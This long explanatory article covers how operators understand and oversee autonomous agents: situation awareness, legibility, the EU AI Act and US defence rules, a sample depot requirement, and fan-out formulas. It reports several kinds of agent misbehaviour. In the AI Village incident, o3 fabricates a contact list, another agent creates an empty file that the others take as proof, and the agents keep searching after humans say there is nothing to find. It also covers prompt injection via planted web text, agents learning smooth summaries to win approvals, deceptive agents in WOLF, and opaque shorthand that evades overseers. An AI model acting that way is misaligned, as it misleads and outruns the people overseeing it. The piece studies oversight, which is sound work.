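# How operators can understand what individual autonomous agents are doing

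## What it means to understand an agent's action

An agent is a machine or program that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without being told each step. Delivery robots, drones, self-driving cars and software that books travel or writes code are examples. The operator is the person responsible for one or more agents while they work, even if someone else gives the commands. Many agents work in a mixed environment, where people, the operator's own agents and sometimes other parties' agents act on the same things, so any of them could have moved a pallet or changed a file. An operator understands an agent's action when they know enough about it to judge, in time, whether to step in.

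Agents differ in how much they do alone. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) reserves the term for AI systems that can both plan what to do and do it in open-ended settings, for example by phoning someone or ordering goods online. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in December 2023, treats being an agent as a matter of degree, which depends on how hard the system's goals are, how complex its surroundings are, how well it copes with the unexpected and how far it can work without supervision. The last factor matters most to an operator, because someone who commands every step knows from those commands what the agent is doing, and learns less this way as the commands become fewer.

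### Five questions about one unexpected action

Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks a software assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Suppose instead that she notices the open booking page before the payment goes through. She has perhaps a minute to decide whether to stop the purchase.

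An operator overseeing an agent that books travel needs to know what the agent is doing, why, and what it will do next. Buying a ticket and holding a fare while comparing prices look much alike on a booking page, but only the purchase is urgent. The right response also depends on why the agent acted. If it misread the request, a clearer instruction will fix the problem. If text that someone planted on a web page steered it, everything it has done since reading that page is suspect. The harm from a delay depends on what the agent does next, which may be to book a hotel.

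She also needs to know whether the agent has the authority to buy the ticket. She let it spend money on groceries, and it is unclear whether that covered air fares. If other people can instruct the same agent, the ticket may even be somebody's legitimate request. Last, she needs to know what the agent has left undone. Nobody has ordered the cream cheese, and she couldn't learn that from the booking page. Stopping an agent can itself leave work unfinished. Shavit and colleagues describe a scheduling agent that is shut down after sending two of the five invitations to a meeting, which leaves two people with an appointment that may never happen.

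The assistant in this story is a language-model agent, and the way such agents work makes some of these questions much easier to answer than others. A language model takes in text and produces more text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a program that gives it a goal, a list of tools it may call (such as a browser, a payment form or a command line) and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model writes a plan or a next step. The program carries out that step and adds the result, such as a web page or an error message, to the text. The model reads the longer text and writes another step. This cycle of planning, acting and observing repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the agent reaches a limit. A coding agent, for instance, writes code, runs it, assesses the output and edits the code, without a person involved between steps.

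The record of one such run, with its messages, actions, results and any written reasoning, is its trace. A complete trace shows what the agent did. To learn why it acted, an operator can read any chain of thought in the trace, which is the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers or acts. However, Shavit and colleagues warned in 2023 that models sometimes do not rely on this reasoning. An operator can predict little about the agent's next step from the trace unless the model has written a plan and keeps to it, and the trace has no entry for an action the agent omitted.

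### Three levels of situation awareness

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had a framework for this problem long before language models. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) presents a model of how people keep track of a changing situation well enough to make decisions in it. Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next.

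Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, describe a case that can illustrate all three levels. A planning agent sends a ground robot to watch a bridge. The robot falls behind schedule while the need to watch the bridge becomes more urgent. An operator who sees on the map that the robot is behind its planned position has reached the first level. She reaches the second if she also understands that this urgency means the delay now endangers the mission, and the third if she foresees that the robot will arrive too late to be of use. She can then tell the planning agent to give more weight to timeliness and assess its revised plan, or suggest diverting a drone and let the agent work out the implications.

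The levels match three of the cheesecake buyer's questions fairly well: what is the agent doing, why, and what will it do next? They are also the basis for a model of what an agent's display should show. Authority and omission fit less well, because the operator cannot judge them from the agent's behaviour alone. She has to compare that behaviour with what the agent was permitted and asked to do. Relatedly, Barnes and colleagues argue that a person and an agent each need to be aware of the other's role as well as the task.

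Endsley names attention and working memory as critical limits on situation awareness. Understanding therefore depends partly on the operator's workload. The same robot on the same map may be clear to an operator watching only that robot but not to one watching twelve.

### Trust, control and inner workings

Understanding an agent is different from trusting it, though people often conflate the two. *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment that separates them unusually well, because its agent never made a mistake. Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology each played a computer game with a software partner, in which the pair had to fetch coloured blocks from nine rooms and drop them off in a set order. Neither player could see the other, and each could see only the blocks in the room it was in.

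Every student played at four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the student ordered each elementary move, such as going to a room or picking up a block. At the second, some of those moves were combined into single commands. At the third, the student could ask for a colour and let the agent choose where to search. At the highest, the student told the agent to achieve the goal, and it did the rest. The agent searched the nearest unsearched room, as most human players did, so its behaviour should have been easy to guess. It reported to the student only when it had completed a task.

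The students found the agent less demanding to work with as its autonomy rose. They also reported being less aware of what it was doing and what it would do next, even though it was completely trustworthy throughout. Johnson and colleagues call this opacity, meaning that team members cannot stay aware enough of one another's state and actions to perform well together.

The students ranked their own sense of awareness, but the researchers did not test what they knew. The researchers also deliberately left out any information that would have helped the players coordinate, so the result concerns autonomy without such support. The effect on speed is also doubtful, because differences in completion time were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues point out that 83 per cent of the students did not get their fastest time at the highest level, but chance alone would give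 75 per cent if the four levels did not differ.

An operator can also understand an agent without trusting it, and often should want to. In the Delft dissertation *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) calls trust appropriate when it matches the agent's actual trustworthiness. For example, an operator who knows that a robot's map is out of date understands the robot better than a colleague who doesn't, and relies on it less.

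A person can also be able to override an agent without understanding its behaviour. Verhagen argues that the authority to intervene and override does not by itself make a person's control meaningful, because the person must also understand the behaviour well enough to know when to step in. Shavit and colleagues similarly worry that a user who must approve many actions quickly, with little context, may end up rubber-stamping them. The cheesecake buyer in their original story has the opposite problem, because by the time she understands what happened, she can no longer undo it.

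An operator can understand an agent's action without knowing how its model works inside. Verhagen distinguishes two branches of research on explainable AI. One explains how a machine-learning model gets from input data to a decision, and the other explains what a goal-driven agent does in terms of its reasons. An engineer could list the image features that led a drone to classify an object as a truck and still not know why the drone then turned for home. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, gives an example from aviation in its 2016 *Summer Study on Autonomy*. In many of the automation-related airliner accidents of the 1990s, the crew had one goal, such as staying on the glide slope towards the runway, while the flight management computer had another, such as executing a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away. Knowing the computer's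 current goal would have helped those crews far more than knowing how it was programmed.

An agent's inner workings matter again when an operator suspects that its stated reasons are not the real ones. Shavit and colleagues mention probes of a model's internal representations as one alternative to written reasoning, though in 2023 they called such methods nascent.

### One agent and the group

The block game also shows how an operator can follow every action of one agent and still miss a problem. At the highest level of autonomy, the student and the agent sometimes both held blocks of the same colour. The team needed different colours, so one of them was wasting effort. Yet each had acted sensibly on what it knew, by picking up a colour the team needed. A reviewer who checked the agent's actions one by one would have found no mistakes. The agent also blocked its partner from entering a room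 far more often at this level than at any other, although again none of its actions was wrong when considered individually.

Watching the total instead of the individuals also leads to errors. The agent's idle time fell sharply as its autonomy rose, which would look like progress to a manager, but the number of rooms the players entered and blocks they delivered stayed fairly constant.

So understanding a group requires knowing how its agents relate to one another, including which are working on the same thing, which are waiting for others, and what passes between them at each handoff, the point where one agent gives another a task, a result or permission. With language-model agents, those exchanges may become hard to read. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), building on work by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, warns of "legibility collapse". Legibility is how quickly and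 correctly an observer can infer an agent's goal from what it does or says. The paper predicts that, in environments agents increasingly shape, those that coordinate often are likely to develop compressed signals, conventions and shorthand for particular roles. The features that make these efficient also make them harder for people to follow. The paper leaves open whether every action and its reasoning must stay readable, or whether it would be enough to have tools that interpret the trace or readable documents that agents write for their overseers.

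### Where the concern came from

Complaints about machines that act without telling anyone predate these agents. Johnson and colleagues trace them to Donald Norman, who wrote of "silent automation" in 1990, and to David Woods and Nadine Sarter, who wrote of "automation surprises" in 1997. In 2012, Johnson and colleagues added the argument that more autonomy can make a team worse if its designers neglect how people and agents depend on each other. They were arguing against a common assumption, which they found in a US Department of Defense roadmap for unmanned systems, that more autonomy means better performance.

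Four years later the Defense Science Board listed six barriers to trust in autonomous systems. Machines may sense and reason differently from people, and may fail to detect changes in their own condition or surroundings. People and machines may not understand each other's goals. Interfaces may be too slow or clumsy, and systems that learn may change so much that earlier test results no longer apply. The sixth barrier combines four shortcomings that directly affect operators. An agent with low observability does not show its current state. If it has low predictability, it gives too little indication of what it will do. If it has low directability, people cannot correct or stop it in time. An agent with low auditability keeps no understandable record of the reasoning behind its actions for later use.

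When language models began to act as agents, researchers made the same demands in new terms. Shavit and colleagues included "Legibility of Agent Activity" among their seven practices. They proposed showing users the agent's reasoning and the results its tools return, together with a ledger of its actions. A ledger slows the agent less than asking for approval does, so it can cover more actions. They also foresaw that agents producing thousands of words per action could write faster than anyone can read. *Visibility into AI Agents*, from the research institute GovAI, extended the question from the single user to society at large and called for information about where, why, how and by whom certain agents are used.

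*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) notes that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex now run for hours or even days, and that their traces are hard for people to interpret at scale. It proposes a shared vocabulary for describing what agents do, with 10 kinds of action divided into 46 subactions and 120 finer categories.

Governments and companies have begun to treat legibility as a requirement in its own right, alongside the legal duties of record-keeping and human oversight in the EU's AI Act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes a companion report with ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Legibility is one of them, separate from auditability, traceable identity, interruptibility and human oversight. Multi-agent stability is another, and the report calls the governance of many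 interacting agents a pressing challenge.

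## Deciding who must understand which actions, and by when

An inspector cannot check a principle such as legibility until someone decides what would count as breaking it. The rule "Operators must understand the agents" does not specify which operators must understand which actions, or by when, so a warehouse could claim to comply by hanging a screen on the wall.

### Turning the principle into a requirement

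Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, describe how engineers justify confidence in a system before using it by building an assurance case. This consists of a claim about what must hold, evidence that bears on it, and an argument for why test evidence supports a claim about the system in the field. "Our operators understand the agents" is a poor claim, because it is hard to imagine a test result that would refute it. After reviewing 240 documented testing practices, Richard and colleagues warn against treating an operator's presence as evidence of oversight, because opaque agents that adapt and delegate work leave the operator with a worse picture of the system and less time to intervene. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, similarly warn against treating a takeover button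 as proof of control.

A claim that operators understand what agents are doing can be tested only if it specifies who must understand which actions, what question they must be able to answer, by when, and how accurately.

The person who needs to understand an agent's action is not always the operator. Zhu and Cai distinguish the person or institution that delegates authority to an agent, the operator who approves or monitors its work, and people the agent affects who neither delegated authority to it nor operate it. A warehouse worker in a robot's path needs to know where the robot is about to go, but not why. The supervisor needs to know the robot's reasons, and an investigator needs its whole history but can wait a day for it.

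Which actions someone must understand depends mostly on what the agent can change. Zhu and Cai grade an agent's authority from making recommendations, through taking reversible actions with approval, to changing things directly. If an agent only makes recommendations, people don't have to understand one until they are about to act on it. Zhu and Cai also grade how directly an agent's actions affect the world, since a short command may affect a live bank while an elaborate one affects only a simulation.

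The question can be any of the five the cheesecake buyer faced, from what the agent is doing to what it has left undone. A requirement should name the questions it covers, because a map may show every robot's position without showing where any of them is going.

The deadline follows from the harm:

time to understand = time until the harm is irreversible − time for the information to arrive − time to act

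If the cheesecake buyer's payment goes through in 60 seconds, the booking page takes 10 seconds to reach her and cancelling takes another 5, she has 45 seconds to work out what is happening. Even a perfect explanation of the purchase is useless to her if the display takes a minute to show it, though that may be soon enough for her bank.

An accuracy requirement must set both the share of wrong actions an operator has to stop and the share of right actions she may stop by mistake, because an operator who stops everything catches every wrong action. These limits determine how many test cases are needed to show that she meets the requirement. Someone who judges only 95 per cent of cases correctly would still get ten independent cases in a row right about 60 per cent of the time, and 59 in a row about 5 per cent of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). It therefore takes 59 cases without a mistake to show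 with 95 per cent confidence that her accuracy is above 95 per cent.

The claim should also expire. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent with a memory becomes a different test object from one week to the next, even without an announced change. They recommend setting conditions under which evidence lapses and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

### What official texts demand

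Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Article 13 requires them to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise the Act in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, guard against over-relying on the system, interpret its outputs, and intervene or reverse what it did. These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

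Article 14 requires overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, which is different from understanding each of its actions. None of the three articles sets a maximum error rate or a deadline by which an overseer must understand an action. Mitchell and colleagues add that governance frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically meet such demands for each decision.

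The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by clearly indicating which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements cover what the weapon is doing and part of what it will do next. A looser requirement, to use technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, covers the reasons for its actions. The directive also limits how much operators have to follow, by requiring a weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, and to stop or ask for further input if it cannot.

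The directive doesn't define "readily" or set times or error rates. It leaves these details to officials, who must formulate "concrete, testable requirements". It also requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it. The directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or anything that isn't a weapon system, so it doesn't apply to unarmed surveillance drones or delivery robots.

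This text may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. The revision was still under way after United Nations talks in Geneva that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian newspaper report based on The Washington Post. At those talks, negotiators responded to American and Russian pressure by deleting draft rules that autonomous weapons must function predictably and that a person must check targets identified by AI. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that would write human judgement into American law, again without specifying what that involves.

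The details will matter more if people give fewer of the commands. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas in current practice a person initiates them. (A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.)

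Other American rules from this period sort uses or actions by their consequences. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the Department of Homeland Security now requires human oversight where an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as civil rights or safety. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that makes developers fully accountable for code that AI writes but requires a person's approval specifically for changes to safety- or security-critical functions. Such rules help operators choose which actions someone must understand, though a person can still approve an action without examining it.

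Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with Five Eyes partners, deal specifically with agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, refers organisations to both for governing single agents and covers the interactions between agents. It defines oversight as keeping agents' activity visible enough that the people responsible can interpret it and intervene. To check whether they can, it suggests measures such as how long approvals wait in a queue and how long reviewers spend on each. It deliberately prescribes no controls and leaves the thresholds to each organisation.

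### How much people should have to understand

One position is that people must be able to understand every individual action, and the best argument for it is that nobody can tell beforehand which actions will matter. The Gradient report describes an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which language-model agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, while four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. Creating an empty file is trivial and easy to undo, so a filter for consequential actions would almost certainly not have flagged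 it.

Accountability also seems to require a complete record. An investigator who wants to know which agent caused a loss needs every action and handoff that led to it, and any missing entry may be the decisive step. Even so, it is much more plausible to require that someone be able to work out any action afterwards than to require that an operator follow every action live. Some problems also have no decisive step to find, because they emerge from many individually reasonable actions, as in the Delft block game. The Gradient report calls this diffuse causation.

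On a rival view, people need to understand only the consequential or irreversible actions, and can judge the rest by their outcome or by how the group behaves. Its proponents can argue that an operator who has to approve a hundred harmless actions will give less thought to the harmful one. The Gradient report suggests leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules, and sending a person any that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or uncertain. Companies consulted for the report already work somewhat like this. They mostly use internal agents for work where a person can review the output or a program can verify it, and where the result matters more than how the agent got there.

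This depends on sorting the actions correctly, which is harder than it looks. The empty file would have been put in the wrong category. An action's category can also change over time; for example, a parcel in the wrong van is easy to retrieve only until the van leaves. Outcomes are a good guide only when they arrive soon and are easy to check. Passing tests may be reasonable evidence that code works, but the Gradient report notes that legal work needs a qualified person to assess it, and that a long-range plan has no correct answer to compare it with. Anyone who adopts this position should therefore also have people check a random sample of the actions classed as harmless.

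The third position is that people cannot manage this much oversight, so requiring them to understand the agents leaves them to blame for actions they cannot control. Mitchell and colleagues, who make the strongest case for this position, point out that the user of an agent often has to do their own work while overseeing the agent, and that repeated requests for approval lead to the rubber-stamping that Shavit and colleagues feared. Overseeing the agent properly would mean judging each step with an expert's knowledge of the task, foreseeing its side effects, and keeping the agent's plan and earlier actions in mind. The material to review arrives faster than anyone can get through it, and seemingly simple questions, such as why the agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice.

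Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse over time. They draw on what Lisanne Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983, which is that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able she is to take over in the rare case when she must. They cite research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also foresee a feedback loop. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and the agent's developers count those approvals as success when they train the next version, agents will learn to write smooth summaries.

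Guidelines and warning messages tell users to audit, review and double-check, but Mitchell and colleagues write that the means to do so are "virtually absent". An approval in the log then shows that a person authorised the action, even if she had no real chance to judge it.

Mitchell and colleagues still want people to oversee agents, with support from developers and employers. For example, overseers could record their own view before they see the agent's, review related actions in groups, and take scheduled breaks, and the job could go to someone who doesn't benefit from approving the actions. They don't think better explanations alone would be enough, since explanations can be wrong and a tired overseer may not read them. They also don't expect people simply to adapt as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions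 that the user has to authorise while a plan is already under way.

The evidence for their boldest claim, that overseeing agents degrades the overseer, is weak. Some of it is developers' accounts of their own boredom, and the cited brain recordings come from people who wrote essays with a language model rather than supervised one. But the case against unfair blame requires much less evidence. If nobody has shown that a person can meet a requirement under normal working conditions, it is unreasonable to hold her responsible for failing to meet it.

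The three positions conflict less once different actions have different deadlines for being understood. An organisation can keep a record from which someone could understand any action within a day, and ask its operator to understand only the consequential ones before they take effect. It can then hold her responsible only while her workload stays within a limit she has shown she can manage.

### Other parties' agents

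All this assumes that the operator can access the information, which depends on who runs the agents. The Gradient report divides deployments into three tiers by the rules that the interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Its operators can in principle find out everything the others can know about an agent, including its instructions, permissions and full trace. In practice, this information may be spread across several agents' contexts, and if agents share one login, the log won't show which of them acted. The report therefore recommends giving each running copy of an agent a separate identity linked to a named person. It also warns organisations against assuming that they are in this tier, because an agent in a customer's browser or at a supplier's sales desk becomes part of the system even though the organisation does not govern it.

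Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, as in a marketplace or a standing contract between a shop and its suppliers. An operator cannot inspect the design, settings or current state of another party's agent, and each organisation's logs cover only its own side. She can know only what the rules make available, such as whom the agent represents, what messages it sent in an agreed format, and what its owner has recorded about its actions. The owner can sign such a record cryptographically, which commits the owner to its accuracy but does not prove that the action happened. Messages can also mislead, because two organisations may use a field called "deadline" or "authorised" to mean different things. The report suggests pooling data to detect patterns that no participant could see alone, such as many agents switching supplier at once. It doesn't propose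 making everyone's agents fully inspectable.

In open environments, an organisation cannot count on common rules. The operator may not know whose agent she is dealing with, what it is trying to achieve, or whether it is an agent at all. Ten apparent counterparties may be one party using ten identities. Inferring intentions from behaviour takes many interactions, and a hostile party can behave well until it matters. In WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, agents playing the deceivers won 70 per cent of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. The report recommends treating every counterparty as untrusted.

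An operator can be required to know what her own agent received from a stranger's agent, disclosed to it, and agreed to, but it would be pointless to require her to know why the stranger's agent did something. Knowing what her own agent did matters more when the other agent belongs to a different organization, because a company that has shipped goods or passed on data to another can't undo that on its own.

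### A sample requirement for a parcel depot

**The following requirement is an illustration.** The depot is invented, and so are all the numbers.

Twenty mobile robots carry parcels across a floor they share with six workers. Five language-model dispatch agents assign parcels to robots and vans, and book collections with outside carriers' agents. One supervisor is responsible for all 25 depot agents during the shift. An investigator at head office looks into losses and accidents.

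| Who | Which actions | What the person must be able to tell | By when | How accurately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each worker | A robot moving within 6 metres of them | Where it will go next | Within 2 seconds of seeing it | 95% of cases |
| Supervisor | A dispatch agent releasing a van, cancelling a collection or spending more than €200 | What it is about to do, why, and whether it has the authority | Within 90 seconds, before the action takes effect | Stops 95% of wrong actions and at most 10% of right ones |
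| Supervisor | Any jam or backlog that delays more than 50 parcels | Which agents it involves, and what will happen if nobody steps in | Within 5 minutes | 90% of cases |
| Investigator | Any action by any of the 25 agents in the past 90 days | What the agent did, on whose instruction, with what recorded reason, and what it left undone | Within one working day | 95% of a random sample |

Five conditions go with the table:

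1. The supervisor receives no more than 12 requests for approval an hour. Beyond that, requests wait and the dispatch agents wait with them.
2. The supervisor can stop any agent individually, and software holds each action in the second row for two minutes so that she has time to do so.
3. For a carrier's agent, the supervisor must be able to tell which company it represents and what it has agreed with the depot. She need not know its reasons.
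4. The evidence that people meet these standards lapses after three months, or as soon as anyone changes an agent's model, instructions, tools or permissions. The depot manager is responsible for renewing it.
5. If the depot breaks any of these conditions, the manager answers for the resulting mistakes, and the supervisor does not.

The two seconds in the first row come from the layout of the floor. A robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second covers 6 metres in 4 seconds, and a worker needs about 2 seconds to step aside, leaving 2. The robot should still have sensors that stop it before it hits anyone, because a worker who is right 95 per cent of the time will be wrong quite often over a year of shifts. The 90 seconds in the second row leave 30 of the 120 for the request to appear on the supervisor's screen and her to press stop.

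Under the table's requirements, the supervisor doesn't have to follow each parcel. She doesn't need to notice if a dispatch agent moves one from van 3 to van 4, but the investigator must be able to explain the move the next day. The same move may contribute to a backlog, so the third row covers the group. The deadline in the second row is just before the van leaves, which is the last chance to catch the mistake while it is easy to fix.

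The limit of 12 requests is a guess until someone measures how many this supervisor can handle. If the dispatch agents made 30 requests an hour in the weeks before Christmas, judging them at 90 seconds each would take 45 minutes of every hour and leave her 15 for the robots, the workers and the backlog. The manager would have to hire a second supervisor, let vans wait, or narrow the second row and accept more mistakes.

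## Working out how many agents one person can follow

The depot's limit of 12 requests an hour and the choice of one supervisor for 25 agents were both guesses. Researchers who study teams of robots have tried to calculate such numbers. They use the term "fan-out" for the number of agents one operator can keep working effectively.

### The basic formula

After an operator gives a robot an instruction, it works acceptably without her for a period called its neglect time (NT). In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich say this period ends when the robot's performance drops below a preset minimum. The operator then spends interaction time (IT) finding and fixing the problem, and the cycle starts again.

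Suppose a depot robot works for 9 minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes 1 minute. The robot then uses a tenth of the operator's time:

share of her time = IT / (NT + IT) = 1 / (9 + 1) = 1/10

She runs out of time when the shares add up to one, which happens at ten robots:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1 = 9/1 + 1 = 10

The 9 is the number of other robots she can help while the first works unattended, and the 1 is the first robot itself.

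*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) tested a similar formula that replaces neglect time with activity time, which is how long a robot keeps making progress after a command, and divides that by interaction time. The two formulas give the same result if the robot keeps working while the operator deals with it, as a car does while someone steers it. If the robot stands still until she has finished, the "+ 1" disappears, and only nine of the ten depot robots are working at any moment.

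Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people race for prize money to find ten targets in a simulated maze, with 18 robots each. The simplest robots stopped at the first obstacle, and people kept an average of 1.5 of them moving. The average was 2.9 for robots that bounced off obstacles and 5.1 for robots that planned a route around whatever was nearby. When Olsen and Wood thinned out the obstacles but kept the same sort of participants, the same robots and the same screen, the average for the planning robots rose to 9.1. A depot therefore can't rely on a fan-out figure measured at another site, or at its own site in a quiet season.

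The neglect time shouldn't come from the manufacturer. Olsen and Wood first measured it by putting robots in random places and timing how long they ran, and the results were much too high. Real operators stepped in sooner because they saw a robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it to sort out a small problem.

### Adding the time robots spend waiting

The basic formula assumes that a robot gets help the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time (WT). A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her:

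fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If depot robots wait 2 minutes on average, fan-out falls from 10 to 9/(1 + 2) + 1 = 4. With the same waits, the operator could supervise all 20 robots only if each worked unattended for 57 minutes, since 57/3 + 1 = 20.

An operator with four such robots would be busy for only 4 minutes in 12, because each robot needs her for 1 minute of its 12-minute cycle. The formula limits how many robots are in trouble at once rather than how busy she is. Each robot spends 3 minutes of the cycle waiting for help or receiving it, so on average one of the four is in trouble at any time. With ten robots and the same waits, it would be two or three. That may be tolerable if they stall in an empty aisle, but not if they stall in front of the loading door. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not an accurate prediction.

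In their experiment, twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. On average, drones lost 82 seconds while the operator dealt with them, 35 seconds in queues, and 264 seconds to problems the operator had not noticed. Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much the software did.

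The 36 per cent cut came with the most automated version, in which drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators with this help became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones and could not control even four.

Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is weak. The software also counted an operator as unaware whenever a drone needed her and she was doing nothing, though she may have been thinking for some of that time. But the gap between 264 seconds and 35 is large, so hiring a second operator to shorten the queue may address the smaller problem.

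### What the formulas leave out

An operator who returns to a robot after nine minutes has to work out what it was doing before she can help it. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: choosing which robot to attend to, working out its goals and problems, finding a solution, and giving the command. The first two should take longer when there are more robots, but the formula treats interaction time as fixed.

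An interaction time measured with a single robot will be too short for ten. If getting her bearings takes the operator at the depot an extra 30 seconds per interaction, fan-out without any waiting falls from 10 to 9/1.5 + 1 = 7. The 30 seconds is invented, and a real figure is hard to get. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from the cursor which drone an operator was working on, but not when she had got her bearings. Olsen and Wood have some indirect evidence. When they sped up the bouncing robots, people could keep fewer of them going at once, and the estimated effort per interaction fell by more than a quarter.

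The formulas also assume that the operator is busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Applying that limit reduces the ten depot robots to seven, before accounting for any waiting. Simulations by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also suggest that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

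A more serious gap, for anyone who has to understand the agents, is that the formulas count a robot as fine as long as its performance stays above the minimum, even if the operator doesn't know what it is doing. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can be closing in on its target quickly while driving into a dead end it will have to back out of. Similarly, if performance were measured in vans released per hour, a dispatch agent that released vans quickly would have a long neglect time even if it sent them to the wrong town.

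Longer neglect times make understanding harder in one respect, because the operator has more work to catch up on. The robot that lets one person supervise 20 robots has done 57 minutes of work since she last looked at it, and she has one minute to catch up and help.

### Commands to individuals and commands to groups

Fan-out assumes that the agents are independent. For robots that coordinate, *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) discusses the operator's difficulty in terms of "cognitive complexity". The idea is similar to how computer scientists describe the growth of a program's work with the size of its input, and it uses the same notation.

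If the operator directs each robot separately and the robots don't affect one another, her effort grows in proportion to the number of robots, n, so twenty robots take about twice the effort of ten. This growth is written O(n). The fan-out formula describes this case.

If an operator gives one command to a whole group of robots, such as "clear the loading bay", and the robots divide the work among themselves, her effort is O(1), meaning it stays roughly the same however many robots there are.

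When robots depend on each other, the effort of coordinating them grows faster than their number. Ten robots form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so if any two could block each other in an aisle, doubling the fleet would roughly quadruple the possible conflicts. The operator won't have to think about every pair, but a fan-out (the number of robots one person can manage at once) measured with robots in separate aisles is a poor guide to how many she can manage when they share an aisle.

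Neglect can even help a swarm, in which the group's behaviour emerges from each robot following simple rules about its neighbours. Sycara and her colleagues (2016) found that delaying a command sometimes improved a swarm's performance, which they call neglect benevolence. The swarm needs time to settle after a command, and a second command that arrives too early can break it up. An operator therefore has to understand when to leave the swarm alone, and she cannot work that out from a formula that assumes performance declines with neglect.

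### One commander and a hundred robots

The US military research agency DARPA tried group commands outdoors in its OFFSET programme. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers "Yes!", based on exercises in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Small drones and wheeled robots searched the town for printed tags that stood for clues, civilians, enemies and explosives, and acted on what they found. The commander directed them through a virtual-reality headset from a room with no view of the robots.

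The commander did not usually steer individual robots. The team wrote a mission plan beforehand of tactics such as watching a particular building. The commander launched the plan in stages and added tactics as information came in. Software could choose robots for a tactic based on their equipment and position, and each robot planned its own route. On 16 November, for example, the commander opened with a plan of eight tactics, and 74 different vehicles set out in the first 35 minutes.

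An algorithm estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise, and treated a score of 60 or more out of 100 as overload. An experimenter also asked the commander to rate their workload, stress and fatigue roughly every ten minutes.

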